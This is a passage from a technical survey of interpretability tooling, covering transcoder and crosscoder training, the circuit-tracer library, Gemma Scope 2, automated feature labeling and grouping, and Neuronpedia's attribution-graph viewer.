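where d is the number of dimensions. Gemma 2 2B has 2,304, so the rescaled vectors have an average length of 48. An SAE needs one scale, but the crosscoder code calculates one for each model. If the base model's vectors had an average length of 240 and the chat model's 320, the scales would be 0.2 and 0.15. Without this step, the model with longer vectors would count for more in the reconstruction error.

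The buffer holds about 524,000 token positions and stores a vector from each of the two models for every position. This takes about 4.8 GB at 16-bit precision, twice as much as an SAE buffer with the same number of positions. Shuffling and refilling work much as they do for an SAE.

Copying a function like this matters because a researcher who copies a coefficient without the scaling rule will train a different dictionary. Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope 2 dictionaries, for example, use activations with a mean squared length of 1. With 2,304 dimensions, the same vectors would be about 48 times as long under the SAELens rule. Their squared error would be about 48² times as large, but an L1 penalty would grow only 48-fold, so λ would have to be 48 times as large to have the same effect. JumpReLU thresholds would also have to be 48 times as large.

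SAE libraries also copy from one another, and their versions of the same method can differ. On October 13, 2025, SAELens added Matryoshka SAEs, which train nested parts of the dictionary to reconstruct the activation on their own. Five days later, the SAELens developers changed the implementation to match the one in dictionary_learning, according to Decode Research's *Releases* (2025).

### How circuit-tracer divided the work

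Hanna and colleagues divide circuit analysis into four steps: training the dictionaries, finding a circuit, visualizing it, and testing it with interventions. When they began building circuit-tracer, many libraries covered training, but only feature-circuits, from Marks and colleagues, covered any of the other steps, and it didn't let users label a circuit interactively. Nobody had published code for the attribution method of Ameisen and colleagues.

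The researchers therefore left training to the existing libraries, partly because it is so expensive, and wrote the other steps themselves. Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski developed the library as Anthropic Fellows, according to Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools*, which announced the release on May 29, 2025. Emmanuel Ameisen and Jack Lindsey, who had helped create the original method, mentored them.

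Much of the rest of circuit-tracer came from earlier software. Its central object, ReplacementModel, combines a language model with its transcoders. By default, ReplacementModel is a subclass of a model class from TransformerLens, a library for recording and changing a model's internal activations. It inherits all of that class's functions, so any intervention that works in TransformerLens also works in circuit-tracer. The researchers also reused the interface for viewing graphs that Ameisen and colleagues had published.

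TransformerLens supports only models that someone has added to it. In January 2026, version 0.3.0 added NNsight, a library that works with Hugging Face language models, as an alternative to TransformerLens. Decode Research's *Releases* describes new tests that check whether the two give identical results. NNsight was slower for interventions, and each new type of model still needed a file listing the locations of its MLPs and other parts.

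The largest technical problem was memory. Hanna and colleagues trained a CLT with 2.5 million features for Gemma 2 2B, which has 26 layers. If the features are spread evenly across the layers, each writes to 13.5 layers on average, so the decoders contain about 78 billion numbers and take up 156 GB at 16-bit precision. The library leaves them on disk and loads only the vectors it needs, which take up about 124 MB for 2,000 active features. A 15 GB GPU is therefore enough for Gemma 2 2B, and the library can handle models of up to 14 billion parameters, compared with 2 billion for earlier open-source tools.

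EleutherAI released another open-source implementation, attribute, at around the same time, according to Hanna and colleagues. EleutherAI thus has separate libraries for training SAEs, training CLTs and computing graphs, while circuit-tracer combines all the steps after training.

### Old weights in a new tool

For Gemma 2 2B, circuit-tracer uses transcoders that Google DeepMind had trained for Gemma Scope, a collection of dictionaries it released in 2024. Hanna and colleagues did not retrain them. The transcoders' model card, *gemma-scope-2b-pt-transcoders*, describes them as SAEs that reconstruct MLP outputs from MLP inputs.

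One of their demonstrations shows that these weights can support circuit analysis. On the Spanish prompt "Hecho: Michael Jordan juega al", the graph contained separate features for basketball and for Spanish. The model normally continued in Spanish, but it continued in English when the researchers multiplied the Spanish features' activations by −2 throughout the text.

They tested their new cross-layer transcoder on a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas. The model initially gave "Austin" a probability of 44%. They multiplied the activations of the Texas features by −4 and set California features, taken from a similar prompt about Oakland, to ten times their original activation. "Sacramento" rose to 30% and "Austin" fell to 9%. Both tests use well-known examples and strong interventions, so they show that the tool and the dictionaries work together but don't measure how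 often the graphs are right.

The table lists public transcoders that circuit-tracer could load by April 2026.

| Model | Per-layer transcoders | Cross-layer transcoders |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | Gemma Scope | 426,000 or 2.5 million features |
| Llama 3.2 1B | New, with ReLU | 524,000 features |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | TopK | None listed |
| Qwen-3, 0.6B to 14B | New, with ReLU | None listed |
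| GPT-OSS 20B | None listed | One set |
| Gemma 3, 270M to 27B | Gemma Scope 2 | Gemma Scope 2, for 270M and 1B only |

Hanna and colleagues trained most of the dictionaries on the list, namely those for Qwen-3 and Llama 3.2 and the two Gemma 2 CLTs. Version 0.5.0 added support for the Llama 3 8B transcoders. This took little new code because TopK weight files have the same format as ReLU ones. Users only have to specify the activation function and the value of k.

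For any other model, the user has to supply transcoders for every MLP. Ordinary SAEs won't work, because circuit-tracer calculates edges from transcoders. The user also needs a configuration file that specifies where each transcoder reads and writes, and sometimes a function to load the weights. To view the graph, they need the strongest text examples for each feature, in Neuronpedia's format. Finding these examples requires running a large body of text through the model. Since version 0.5.0, users can keep these example files on their own computer instead of uploading them.

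### What Gemma Scope 2 contains

Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope 2 for the Gemma 3 models in December 2025. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) describes dictionaries for five model sizes, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, each with a base and a chat version.

| Dictionary | Where it was trained | Features | Model sizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE | Attention output, MLP output and residual stream of every layer | 16,000 or 262,000 | All |
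| Transcoder, with or without a skip connection | MLP of every layer | 16,000 or 262,000 | All |
| Crosscoder | Four layers together | 65,000 to 1 million | All |
| CLT, with or without skip connections | All layers together | 262,000 or 524,000 | 270M and 1B |

The release also includes SAEs and transcoders in more sizes and sparsity levels for the four layers used in the crosscoders. By January 2026, there were over 64 million SAE and transcoder features across the ten models, according to *Assistant Axis, Gemma Scope 2, SAELens, New Circuit Tracing, and NNsight* (Chanin, Hanna and colleagues, 2026).

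All four kinds of dictionary are trained in mostly the same way. They use JumpReLU and the penalty on squared distance from a target L0, and every run has the same learning rate and the same window for training the thresholds. Another penalty applies to features that fire too often, which were a problem in earlier JumpReLU SAEs. McDougall and colleagues used an aggressive version of this penalty, which eliminated every feature that fired on more than 10% of tokens. According to Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, all the dictionaries also used a version of Matryoshka training.

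For the chat models, the team fine-tuned the base models' dictionaries on Gemma's answers to user prompts from public datasets. This is faster than training new ones, and it makes the two versions of a dictionary easier to compare because many features keep the same index.

The team adapted its software from the code that Tom Lieberum and Vikrant Varma designed for the first Gemma Scope. For single-layer dictionaries, the team kept its methods for shuffling and for dividing work among devices. The multi-layer dictionaries required a new way to divide the decoder weights, as well as sparse kernels based on Leo Gao's.

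### Building crosscoders from trained SAEs

Training multi-layer dictionaries takes a lot of compute, so McDougall and colleagues built the starting weights for theirs from single-layer dictionaries they had already trained. Here a successor method reused learned features as well as code.

Their first attempt was to join parts of several single-layer dictionaries together. Since Matryoshka training puts the more general features first, they took the beginning of each list. But the same concept often appeared in several layers, so the combined dictionary had many duplicates. They changed the procedure as follows:

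1. Take features from the beginning of the earliest layer's list.
2. For each one, find the most similar feature in each later layer and cross it off.
3. Move to the next layer and choose only from the features that remain.

The similarity measure was the dot product dᵢ · eⱼ, which has the same form as the fixed part of a connection in Dunefsky and colleagues' circuit analysis. The value is likely to be high if both features represent the same concept, but it could also be high if one concept regularly leads to another, in which case the procedure would discard a useful feature.

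The combined dictionary initially has too many active features, so training starts with a high L0 target and lowers it over 50,000 steps. The crosscoders suit this method because each of their features reads from only one layer, as an SAE feature does.

In one crosscoder, the decoder vectors were still fairly similar to their starting values when training ended. McDougall and colleagues take this as a sign that single-layer features are good approximations to what a multi-layer dictionary needs. It could also mean that training failed to move the features far. Shabalin and Piotrowski saw this problem mainly with TopK, and Gemma Scope 2 uses JumpReLU, so McDougall and colleagues' explanation is plausible. Training a second crosscoder from random weights and comparing its features would be a better test.

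### Loading the new dictionaries

The Gemma Scope 2 weights were public, but circuit-tracer could not use them directly. The library's developers created new repositories with the necessary configuration files and, in version 0.3.0, added support for Gemma 3 through NNsight. At first, users could view graphs only for the 270M models and some of the 1B models, because the others lacked files of feature examples.

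The skip connections also exposed a bug. When calculating error nodes, circuit-tracer had left the skip connection out:

correct error = MLP output − features − skip connection

old calculation = MLP output − features

Release notes from Decode Research describe a bug that inflated the error nodes and their outgoing edges in graphs for Gemma 3 and for Llama 3.2 1B with skip transcoders. The old code left out the skip connection's contribution when it calculated the error. If an MLP writes 5 units in some direction, with 3 coming from features and 1.5 from the skip connection, the error is 0.5, but the old code would have reported 2. Version 0.3.1 fixed the bug on January 14, 2026. Because the bug made only skip transcoders look worse, comparisons with ordinary transcoders depend on which version of the code produced the graphs.

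The same release fixed a problem with chat models. Their transcoders were not trained on the first four positions of a prompt, which always contain the same formatting tokens, but circuit-tracer had been ignoring errors only at the first position. From version 0.4.0, the library rejects a prompt for these models unless it begins with the markers for the start of a user's turn. Such training details are hard to infer from the weights alone, so people who reuse a dictionary also need to know how its developers trained it.

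Google DeepMind recommends the skip transcoders for circuit analysis because the skip connections improved reconstruction. The skip connections also made the graphs smaller for both transcoders and CLTs, but McDougall and colleagues illustrate this with only one prompt, an incomplete acronym. On GPT-2, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues had found that skip connections did not improve the replacement score of per-layer transcoders. The evidence that skip connections help is therefore stronger for reconstruction than for circuit analysis.

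In 2026, version 0.4.0 of circuit-tracer let users explain the difference between two possible output tokens, the kind of comparison Marks and colleagues had made with SAEs. In April, Neuronpedia added graphs for Qwen3-1.7B that combine transcoders with OpenMOSS's Lorsa heads, which represent attention. In August, it introduced interp-engine, intended as a fast, standardized engine for interpretability work.

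### Methods that spread without code

*Anthropic's JumpReLU training method is really good* reports that Anthropic's JumpReLU recipe came without code, so SAELens developers had to implement it from a description. The recommended settings show how much a short recipe leaves to the implementer. The SAELens guide's example for Anthropic's version trains the thresholds with a window of width 2, while its example for Google DeepMind's original version uses 0.01. Both examples rescale activations in the same way, so the 200-fold difference comes from the recipe. The guide also specifies a penalty schedule, a reduced learning rate in the last fifth of training, and a coefficient of 0.000003 for the pre-activation loss.

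People also passed on experience directly. Lin writes that Anthropic spent significant time helping other organizations, including his own, understand and implement its circuit work. Four teams divided the work of training and testing eleven kinds of transcoder for the comparison in *The Circuits Research Landscape*. Little of this kind of help is visible in the finished software, so counting shared files would understate how much the groups learned from one another.

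Outsiders cannot inspect the laboratories' internal code, which leaves a larger gap in the record. McDougall and colleagues state that Google DeepMind adapted its SAE code for Gemma Scope 2. Anthropic's published recipe for its CLTs shows that the loss and activation function came from SAEs, but not whether the engineers extended their SAE trainer or wrote a new one.

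## Feature labels and automated explanations

A trained dictionary identifies its features only by number. To read an attribution graph, a researcher has to know, for example, that feature 5943 in layer 21 relates to cities. Collections such as Gemma Scope 2 have far too many features for people to label, so language models write most of the descriptions. Researchers first used this procedure on neurons, then on SAEs, and needed almost no changes to apply it to transcoders. Circuits were harder because they also require a description of what a feature causes.

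### From neurons to yes-or-no questions

The 2023 SAE papers adopted a method from Steven Bills and colleagues in which a language model describes a feature from the examples that activate it most strongly, then predicts its activations from the description. The description's score is the correlation between predicted and actual activations, which depends mostly on the strongest activations. Suppose a feature has activations of 0, 8, 0 and 2 on four tokens, and the predictions are 0, 10, 0 and 0. The correlation is 0.97, even though the model predicts no activation on one of the two tokens where the feature fires.

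Predicting a number for every token is also expensive for a large dictionary. In 2024, Gonçalo Paulo, Alex Mallen, Caden Juang and Nora Belrose released an open pipeline for SAE features, described in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*. Its cheaper tests include detection and fuzzing, which ask a language model yes-or-no questions about whole passages and about highlighted tokens:

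score = (true cases accepted + false cases rejected) ÷ all cases

In detection, the false cases are passages where the feature doesn't fire, and in fuzzing they are passages with the wrong tokens highlighted. If the language model accepts four of five true cases and rejects three of five false ones, the score is 70%.

A feature can score high on detection but lower on fuzzing. For example, if a feature fires on the word "goal" in football reports and its description is "football", a language model can easily pick out the right passages, but the description doesn't specify which word the feature fires on.

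### Why the procedure carried over

Describing and scoring a feature requires only text and the feature's activation on each token. Transcoder and crosscoder features have one activation per token, just as SAE features do, regardless of how many layers or models a crosscoder reads, although a crosscoder for two models requires running the text through both. Researchers therefore kept the same description and scoring methods, which later allowed Paulo and colleagues to compare SAEs with transcoders.

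Ameisen and colleagues used automated scores for CLTs, per-layer transcoders and neurons. To make the neurons a fair baseline, they ignored neuron activations below a threshold when building graphs, and chose the threshold so that the neurons scored about as well as their smallest dictionaries.

Detection and fuzzing scores don't evaluate a feature's decoder, because they are based on the feature's activations, which depend on its encoder. If a researcher replaced every decoder vector in a transcoder with a random one, the transcoder would no longer imitate the MLP, but its scores would stay the same.

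### The feature that was not a sum

In a circuit, a feature's decoder matters as much as its encoder, because it determines how the feature affects later features and the output. Ameisen and colleagues sometimes started from automated labels but generally found human labels more reliable. Features in early layers often fire on particular tokens, and features in late layers often promote particular tokens, so both are fairly easy to label. Features in the middle layers are more abstract, so to label them the researchers also looked at which tokens each feature promotes and which other features it connects to.

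People also mislabel features when they work from text examples. In their study of addition, the researchers labeled one feature "the sum ends in 5" because of the text that followed it in the examples, but it was a feature for "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9". They found such errors by plotting each feature's activation on two-digit addition problems. A true "ends in 5" feature would fire on both 36 + 59 and 42 + 53, while the "6 + 9" feature fires only on the first.

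The difference matters because the two features belong to different steps. If each number contributes separately to a feature's score before the activation function, then

score(1 + 4) + score(2 + 3) = score(1 + 3) + score(2 + 4)

If each digit contributes separately to a feature's score, the scores for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 have the same total as the scores for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4. A feature that fires on both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 (taking zero as the threshold) makes that total positive, so it must also fire on at least one of 1 + 3 and 2 + 4, whose sums are 4 and 6. No feature can therefore detect "the sum is 5" in one step from separate inputs. The model needs intermediate features for particular pairs of digits, and the wrong label hides this step.

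### Labels that include the output

In June 2025, Neuronpedia introduced a labeling method that uses more information about outputs. Lin (2025) explains in *Circuit Tracer + New Auto-Interp Method* that the site's previous main method, based on that of Bills and colleagues, missed many "say X" features, whose role is to predict the next token. The new method also gives the language model a list of the tokens that the feature most strongly promotes and a list of the tokens that immediately follow its strongest activations in the text. It prompts the model for a very short answer.

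The old method described the layer 21 feature mentioned above as a mixture of locations, political words and code. The feature's promoted tokens were all cities, and the new label is "cities". For a feature in layer 20, the old method produced "citation numbers", even with Claude 3.7 Sonnet writing the description. The token after each of the feature's strongest activations was "8", so the new method labeled it "say 8", although its promoted tokens were unrelated to the number 8.

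Neuronpedia applied the method to the last ten layers of the Gemma Scope transcoders for Gemma 2 2B and made the results the default labels in its attribution graphs. The method counts as *adapted* because SAE dashboards already showed promoted tokens to human readers. Lin supports the method with examples rather than scores, and acknowledges that short labels based on token lists may miss subtle patterns in longer texts.

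The additional lists might not have prevented the mistake about addition. The "6 + 9" feature directly promotes numbers ending in 5, and those numbers tend to follow it. A label such as "say a number ending in 5" would describe its output correctly but omit the inputs that distinguish it from a sum feature.

Looking only at the immediate output has another drawback. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ADAG*, point out that a unit can respond to text far behind it and influence tokens far ahead. In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the eight preceding tokens were enough to explain a neuron's activation well only in the first three layers. They therefore measure two things for a unit with activation m:

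effect of input token i on the unit = xᵢ · ∂m/∂xᵢ

effect of the unit on output token j = m × ∂(logit of j)/∂m

Here xᵢ is the token's embedding. If a unit has an activation of 2 and the gradient for "Austin" is 0.5, it contributes 1 to the score of "Austin", even if the effect passes through later layers and positions. A language model describes each set of effects, and a second model predicts the effects from the description alone. The description's score is a correlation, as in the method of Bills and colleagues, but it also covers what the unit causes.

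Arora and colleagues compared an expert's descriptions with a language model's on eight groups of neurons that people had selected from the circuit for "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" For effects of the input, the expert's descriptions scored an average of 0.78 and the model's 0.77. For effects on the output, the averages were 0.65 and 0.81. The language model had an advantage because the researchers used the same score to pick the best of its 20 attempts for each group.

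### Why people group features by hand

Even with perfect labels, a graph can contain several nodes that play the same role. In the prompt for the acronym "NDAG", Ameisen and colleagues found three features active on "Digital", which respond to the word in different cases and contexts. For the acronym, only the word's first letter matters, and all three features have positive edges to the same later nodes, so the researchers combined them into one supernode. Feature splitting increases the need for such groups because it divides one concept among many features.

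The researchers had no fixed rule for grouping features into supernodes. Depending on the mechanism they wanted to explain, they grouped features that fire in similar contexts, promote similar tokens or have similar edges. They generally wanted the features in a supernode to promote one another and to push later nodes in the same direction. Some features fit their supernode only on the prompt being studied. For example, the "Michael Jordan" supernode includes a feature that fires more strongly on "synergy".

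This flexibility makes grouping hard to automate. Ameisen and colleagues tried clustering features by their decoder vectors and by their connections in the graph, but no automated method produced all the groupings they needed. Three features for "Digital" may write different vectors but have the same role in an acronym, and those same features might need separate groups on a prompt about capitalization. SAE research had no ready-made solution, so the researchers *rebuilt* supernodes as a new manual step.

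*LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (Patel, Zhang and Hu, 2026) reports that annotating a graph by hand takes one to two hours. In August 2025, Lindsey and colleagues listed automating this work as an open question, along with how well language models can interpret a graph.

### Grouping by test prompts

Later that year, *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting* (Birardi and Paulo, 2025) proposed checking where each feature activates on a few additional prompts about the same concepts. One feature in the Dallas graph seems to respond to "is". On the other prompts it also activates on "the" and "as", and all three words come right before "capital". Fixed rules then classify it as a "say capital" feature. Features with the same role and name form a supernode. A language model writes the prompts, but a researcher can trace every assignment to a particular rule.

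For the Dallas prompt, the method grouped 458 of 1,182 CLT features into eight supernodes. The resulting graph had a replacement score of 0.53, compared with 0.30 for a graph annotated by a person. The higher score is partly due to the graph's much larger size, since the person used only 21 features.

A better test is whether the groups control the answer. Birardi and Paulo suppressed the features for one state, its city and its capital, or some of these, and amplified the corresponding features for another state. If the groups are right, the model should name the other state's capital. With Texas as the target and each of the other 49 states as the starting point, the automatic Texas groups succeeded 40 times and the human ones 38 times. Random features never succeeded. The comparison varied only the Texas groups because no human annotations existed for the other states.

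They then tried all pairs of states and three other types of question:

| Question | Pairs | Success with labeled groups | Success with random features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of the state containing a city | 2,450 | 72.8% | 0.7% |
| Author of the book in which a character appears | 90 | 77.8% | 0.0% |
| Founder of the company that makes a product | 132 | 41.7% | 7.6% |
| First name of a painting's artist | 90 | 18.9% | 1.1% |

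The random sets had the same number of features in each layer as the labeled groups. For both, the researchers tried several combinations of groups and searched for the best amplification, so the figures show how often at least one setting works. The weak results for products and paintings have no human baseline, so it is hard to tell whether the groups, the CLT or the graphs caused them. All four types also have the same two-step structure, and the researchers had refined the rules on pilot examples.

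### Grouping by effects

Arora and colleagues instead cluster units by their effects. Let a be the similarity between two units' input effects and b the similarity between their output effects, with negative values set to zero. Their combined similarity is

2ab / (a + b)

If a is 0.9 and b is 0.1, the result is 0.18, while their ordinary average is 0.5. Two units that respond to the same words but push the output in different directions therefore tend to end up in separate groups. With 64 groups, almost no pairs within a group had entirely opposite effects on the output, compared with 10.3% for k-means, a standard clustering method. A person still has to choose the number of groups.

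The method worked on the Dallas question without human labels. Setting the neurons in one automatically labeled group, "Dallas Texas", to zero lowered the probability of "Austin" from 96.5% to 52.7% and raised that of "Oklahoma" to 22.1%. These experiments used neurons, but the method can also use transcoder features.

### Grouping by description

By August 2026, Patel and colleagues had tried the simpler method of asking a language model to group features by their descriptions. GPT-5 mini first describes each transcoder feature from five text examples and the tokens the feature promotes or suppresses. It forms groups from the 50 most influential features, assigns the rest in batches, and merges or removes groups. The instructions require separate groups for features that represent a concept and features that promote the word for it. A small graph costs about 5 cents to process, and a large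 one about 60 cents.

The researchers compared these groups with human-made ones on 15 graphs for Gemma 2 2B. They adapted detection to supernodes in two ways. In feature detection, a language model reads a description of the group and picks out the one feature that belongs to it from ten feature descriptions. In text detection, the model picks the five passages out of ten that activate the group's features.

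| Groups | Feature detection | Text detection | Features per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 66.6% | 81.8% | 4.9 |
| Automatic, 50 most influential features | 80.8% | 81.7% | 4.0 |
| Automatic, all features | 93.4% | 83.2% | 26.4 |
| Random | 22.1% | 54.7% | Not given |

The automatic groups did better than the human ones in feature detection, but that test favors them. GPT-5 mini grouped the features by their descriptions, and the test measures whether the descriptions in a group match. A person may group features with different descriptions because they play the same role on the prompt. In text detection, which uses the original passages, the automatic and human groups did about equally well.

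For 97 of 100 questions about capitals, the pipeline found a supernode for the intermediate state or country. Suppressing these supernodes made the correct answer less likely, and doubling their activation made it more likely. But unlike a state, a step in a calculation may not have a name that can appear in a feature's description.

On about 200 addition problems, only 12 of 1,885 supernodes had names that referred to an arithmetic mechanism. Most names referred to digits or symbols in the prompt, and nearly all the rest referred to numbers in the output. The supernodes still scored 87% on feature detection and 70% on text detection. Patel and colleagues conclude that the scores measure whether a supernode is coherent, not whether it explains the computation. Their pipeline ignores each feature's layer, position and edges, which people use when they trace a circuit.

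Automated labeling makes it practical to search many graphs. Patel and colleagues annotated 1,000 graphs for sentences from Wikipedia, had a language model rate them, and read the ten most promising. Two were interesting. In one, the model being studied had to continue "the highway begins to follow the North", and features for rivers were active although the text hadn't mentioned water. The model then wrote "Fork of the Flathead River".

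### High scores without training

A high automated interpretability score can't by itself show that a feature reflects something the model learned. According to Birardi and Paulo's summary of *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (Thomas Heap and colleagues, 2025), SAEs can get similar scores, and similar reconstruction results, on trained transformers and on random ones, which have learned nothing. Hanna and colleagues cite Heap's paper when they call the evaluation of feature descriptions an open question.

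The result makes sense because even a random transformer gives each token its own embedding, and traces of that embedding remain in later activations. An SAE can pick out these traces as features for individual tokens, and such features are easy to describe. The shuffled-weights control of Bricken and colleagues had already revealed the problem in 2023, though the trained and shuffled models still differed on other measures.

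Partly in response to Heap and colleagues, Birardi and Paulo designed their random feature sets. Their test checks whether a label identifies features that change the answer in a predictable way. An untrained model could not pass it because it has not learned any state capitals. But the random sets come from a trained model, so the experiment doesn't show how transcoder features from an untrained one would score.

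The objection very probably extends to transcoders, because detection and fuzzing score their features the same way as SAE features. A random MLP also computes a function of its input, and a transcoder can learn to imitate it. Good scores and good reconstruction together would therefore not prove that the features describe a learned computation. Transcoder scores may depend less on easy single-token features. Dunefsky and colleagues found fewer of these in the transcoder than in the SAE, though their sample was small.

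Uncertainty about how much of a score reflects the model's training matters less when comparing dictionaries trained on the same model, such as SAEs and transcoders, or CLTs and per-layer transcoders. These comparisons can still show which features are easier to describe. To find out how much of a transcoder's score reflects the model's training, researchers would have to train the same transcoder on a randomized copy of the model and score both sets of features in the same way.

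## Feature dashboards and Neuronpedia as the interface for circuit graphs

A label summarizes a feature in a few words. To check the label, a researcher opens the feature's dashboard, a page that shows where the feature fires and how it affects the output. SAE researchers settled on a layout for these pages in 2023 and 2024. The 2025 attribution-graph viewer includes nearly the same page as a panel, but most of the rest of the viewer is new.

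### What a dashboard shows

A typical example is Neuronpedia's page for feature 1430 of an SAE on layer 53 of Gemma 3 27B's chat version. Its label, which Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite wrote, describes the feature as a response to the beginnings of web addresses. The page lists no score for this label, so a reader has to judge it from the other panels. Neuronpedia's feature pages offer the following:

| Panel | Contents | Purpose |
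|---|---|---|
| Text examples | Passages where the feature fires, with its activation on each token | To find what the passages have in common |
| Promoted and suppressed tokens | Output tokens that the feature makes more or less likely | To see what the feature does, since the examples show only when it fires |
| Activation density | How often the feature fires, and how strongly | To spot features that fire too often to have one clear meaning |
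| Similar features | Other features whose vectors point in nearly the same direction | To find near-duplicates |
| Live test | The feature's activation on text that the user types | To try the label on cases that the examples don't cover |
| Configuration | The dictionary, and the text behind the examples | To reproduce the page and judge what the examples could have missed |

The token lists come from the weights alone. The software takes the dot product of the feature's decoder vector with each token's unembedding vector and lists the tokens with the highest and lowest values. These lists can mislead for features in early layers, because later layers may change the feature's output.

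The configuration limits which examples a dashboard can show. The examples for feature 1430 come from 238,145 prompts of 512 tokens, or about 122 million tokens, all from two collections of chats. A feature that fires once in ten million tokens would have about twelve examples. A feature for something that people rarely discuss with chatbots might have none.

The page needs only an activation on each token and a vector that the feature writes, so it worked for transcoder features without changes.

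### From Anthropic's pages to a public site

Later dashboards followed the feature pages that Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic made in 2023. Callum McDougall wrote sae_vis, an open library that makes such pages for anyone's SAE, and announced it on March 31, 2024 (McDougall, 2024, *SAE-VIS*). It had two views. One showed a single feature, as Anthropic's pages did. The other took a prompt and listed the features that scored highest on it, by a measure the user chose. An attribution graph also starts from a prompt, but adds the connections between features.

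Other teams quickly adopted the library. In comments on McDougall's *sae vis announcement post*, a Google DeepMind researcher wrote that it had saved the team from building its own, and Neuronpedia reported using it extensively for dashboards. *SAEDashboard*, a later tool for making dashboards in large numbers, is a modified copy of the library. Anthropic again used a similar design for its own pages in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, its May 2024 study of SAE features in Claude 3 Sonnet.

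Lin (2025), in *Neuronpedia is Now Open Source*, recounts that he started Neuronpedia in the summer of 2023 as a reference for the neurons of GPT-2 Small, using data and code from OpenAI and from Neel Nanda's Neuroscope. It soon became a game in which players wrote explanations of neurons and a language model scored them. Players submitted over 10,000 explanations, and half scored higher than GPT-4's. In early 2024, on Joseph Bloom's advice, Lin closed the game and turned the site into a service for researchers, mainly those working on SAEs. By March 2025, when he published the code, the site held more than 60 million features and concepts from 11 models, with 50 million explanations.

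### Inside the graph viewer

Ameisen and colleagues describe the feature panel in their viewer as similar to the pages in *Scaling Monosemanticity*. They designed the rest of the viewer so that users could trace the main paths through a graph, return to nodes they had already visited, and load a feature's details only when needed.

On Neuronpedia, a user can type a prompt such as "The capital of the state containing Dallas is" and get its attribution graph in a few seconds. The graph arranges nodes by prompt token from left to right and by model layer from bottom to top. Clicking a node opens its feature panel and a list of its strongest inputs and outputs. An SAE dashboard has no such list, because features of an SAE at a single site do not feed into one another.

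The user then pins the nodes that seem important. Pinned nodes appear in a separate, smaller diagram, where the user can rename them and combine them into supernodes. Since August 2025, users have also been able to suppress or amplify nodes from the same page. In a demonstration by Lin, suppressing the "capital" supernode changed the answer from "Austin" to "Texas". Suppressing the "Texas" supernode changed it to "Albany", the capital of New York. The model still named a state capital, which suggests that the "Texas" supernode represents the state and not the request for a capital. Lin calls such results strong evidence for a circuit but not proof.

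The URL of an SAE dashboard links to a feature, while the URL of a graph can also record which nodes a researcher pinned and how they grouped them. A colleague who opens it sees the proposed explanation and can check each node against its examples.

| Part of the viewer | Counterpart on SAE pages | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Text examples and promoted tokens | The same panels | Kept |
| Labels | One label per feature, now editable for a single graph | Adapted |
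| Steering | Changing one feature, now also a whole supernode | Adapted |
| Addresses | A link to a feature, now also to an analysis | Adapted |
| Canvas, connection lists, pinning and supernodes | None | Rebuilt |

### A file format that several tools share

Anthropic published the viewer's code, and circuit-tracer and Neuronpedia adopted it. Tools that share a viewer also have to store their graphs in the same way, so Neuronpedia's *Upload Graph & Feature Details Instructions and Validators* defines two file types, both based on Anthropic's formats.

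A graph file lists nodes and links. Each node has a layer, a token position, a feature number, a type and a label. It can also have an activation and an influence score used for pruning. Each link has a source, a target and a weight. A node's type is free text, so a new kind of node does not require a new format.

A feature file contains a small version of the old dashboard. It must have a feature number and text examples sorted into bands by activation, and it can also list the tokens the feature promotes and suppresses. It has no field for the kind of dictionary, so a neuron, an SAE feature and a transcoder feature could all use the same file format.

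Keeping the two apart saves work. A graph made with the Gemma Scope transcoders can point to feature pages that Neuronpedia already hosts, so nobody has to upload the examples again. The only complication is numbering. Each layer's transcoder numbers its features from zero, but the format has room for just one number, so the layer l and the index i have to be combined:

number = (l + i)(l + i + 1) ÷ 2 + i

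Feature 5943 in layer 21, which Neuronpedia's newer labeling method calls "cities", becomes 17,793,573. No other combination of layer and index gives that number.

Researchers can therefore upload graphs made with other software. According to Lin, Goodfire researchers uploaded one for GPT-2 Small, and EleutherAI researchers uploaded one for a small four-layer model. The format also lets outside tools analyze the graphs. Lin, Chanin and Hanna (2026), in *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers*, mention one by Michael Kenney that loads any compatible graph and searches it for small, recurring patterns of connections, a technique from systems biology.

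### How much people used it

The public viewer opened on May 29, 2025, with graphs for Gemma 2 2B. Users had generated almost 5,000 graphs by June 13, and Lindsey and colleagues put the total at over 7,000 in August. The rate fell from more than 300 graphs a day in the first two weeks to roughly 40 a day over the next eight weeks. Many of the early graphs probably came from people who were just trying the tool, and the totals don't show how many graphs anyone studied closely. Neuronpedia's home page gave no newer total in November 2026.

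Prompt length also limited what people could do. In August 2025, Neuronpedia added graphs for Qwen3-4B, a model that can write out its reasoning before it answers. But the site accepted prompts of at most 64 tokens, and written reasoning is usually far longer. Prompts of more than 16 tokens already crowded the canvas, so Neuronpedia added a button that spreads the tokens out and lets the user scroll sideways.

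### Methods that do not need an SAE

Neuronpedia has since added several methods that are less and less like SAEs. The parts of the interface it could reuse for each method show which parts depend on a learned dictionary.

Adding attention to circuit graphs required few changes to Neuronpedia's interface. In the April 2026 graphs for Qwen3-1.7B, OpenMOSS's Lorsa heads appear as triangles and transcoder features as circles. Neuronpedia reused the canvas, the connection list and the pages of text examples, and made two additions for attention. Pointing at a token in an example shows the head's attention pattern there, and the connection list includes the features that explain why the head attends from one position to another.

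OpenAI's weight-sparse transformer appeared the same month. It is a model of Python code with so few connections that researchers can study its neurons directly instead of training a dictionary. Lin and colleagues reused text examples and automated labels, but had to change both. An SAE feature's activation is never negative, so its page needs only one set of examples, but negative activations in the weight-sparse model have their own meaning. One neuron activates most positively on the keyword "for" and most negatively on the function "sorted". The new page shows positive and negative examples side by side, with a separate label for each set.

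The text used for the examples was also wrong for this model, because ordinary Python files contain comments and variable names with words that the model had never seen in training. The strongest activations on these words made no sense, so Neuronpedia removed or replaced them and regenerated the pages. It also wrote new labeling instructions, because the old ones produced descriptions such as "snippets of code". The circuits have their own viewer, which draws the channels of the residual stream as vertical lines. Lin and colleagues warn that nobody has fully validated this release.

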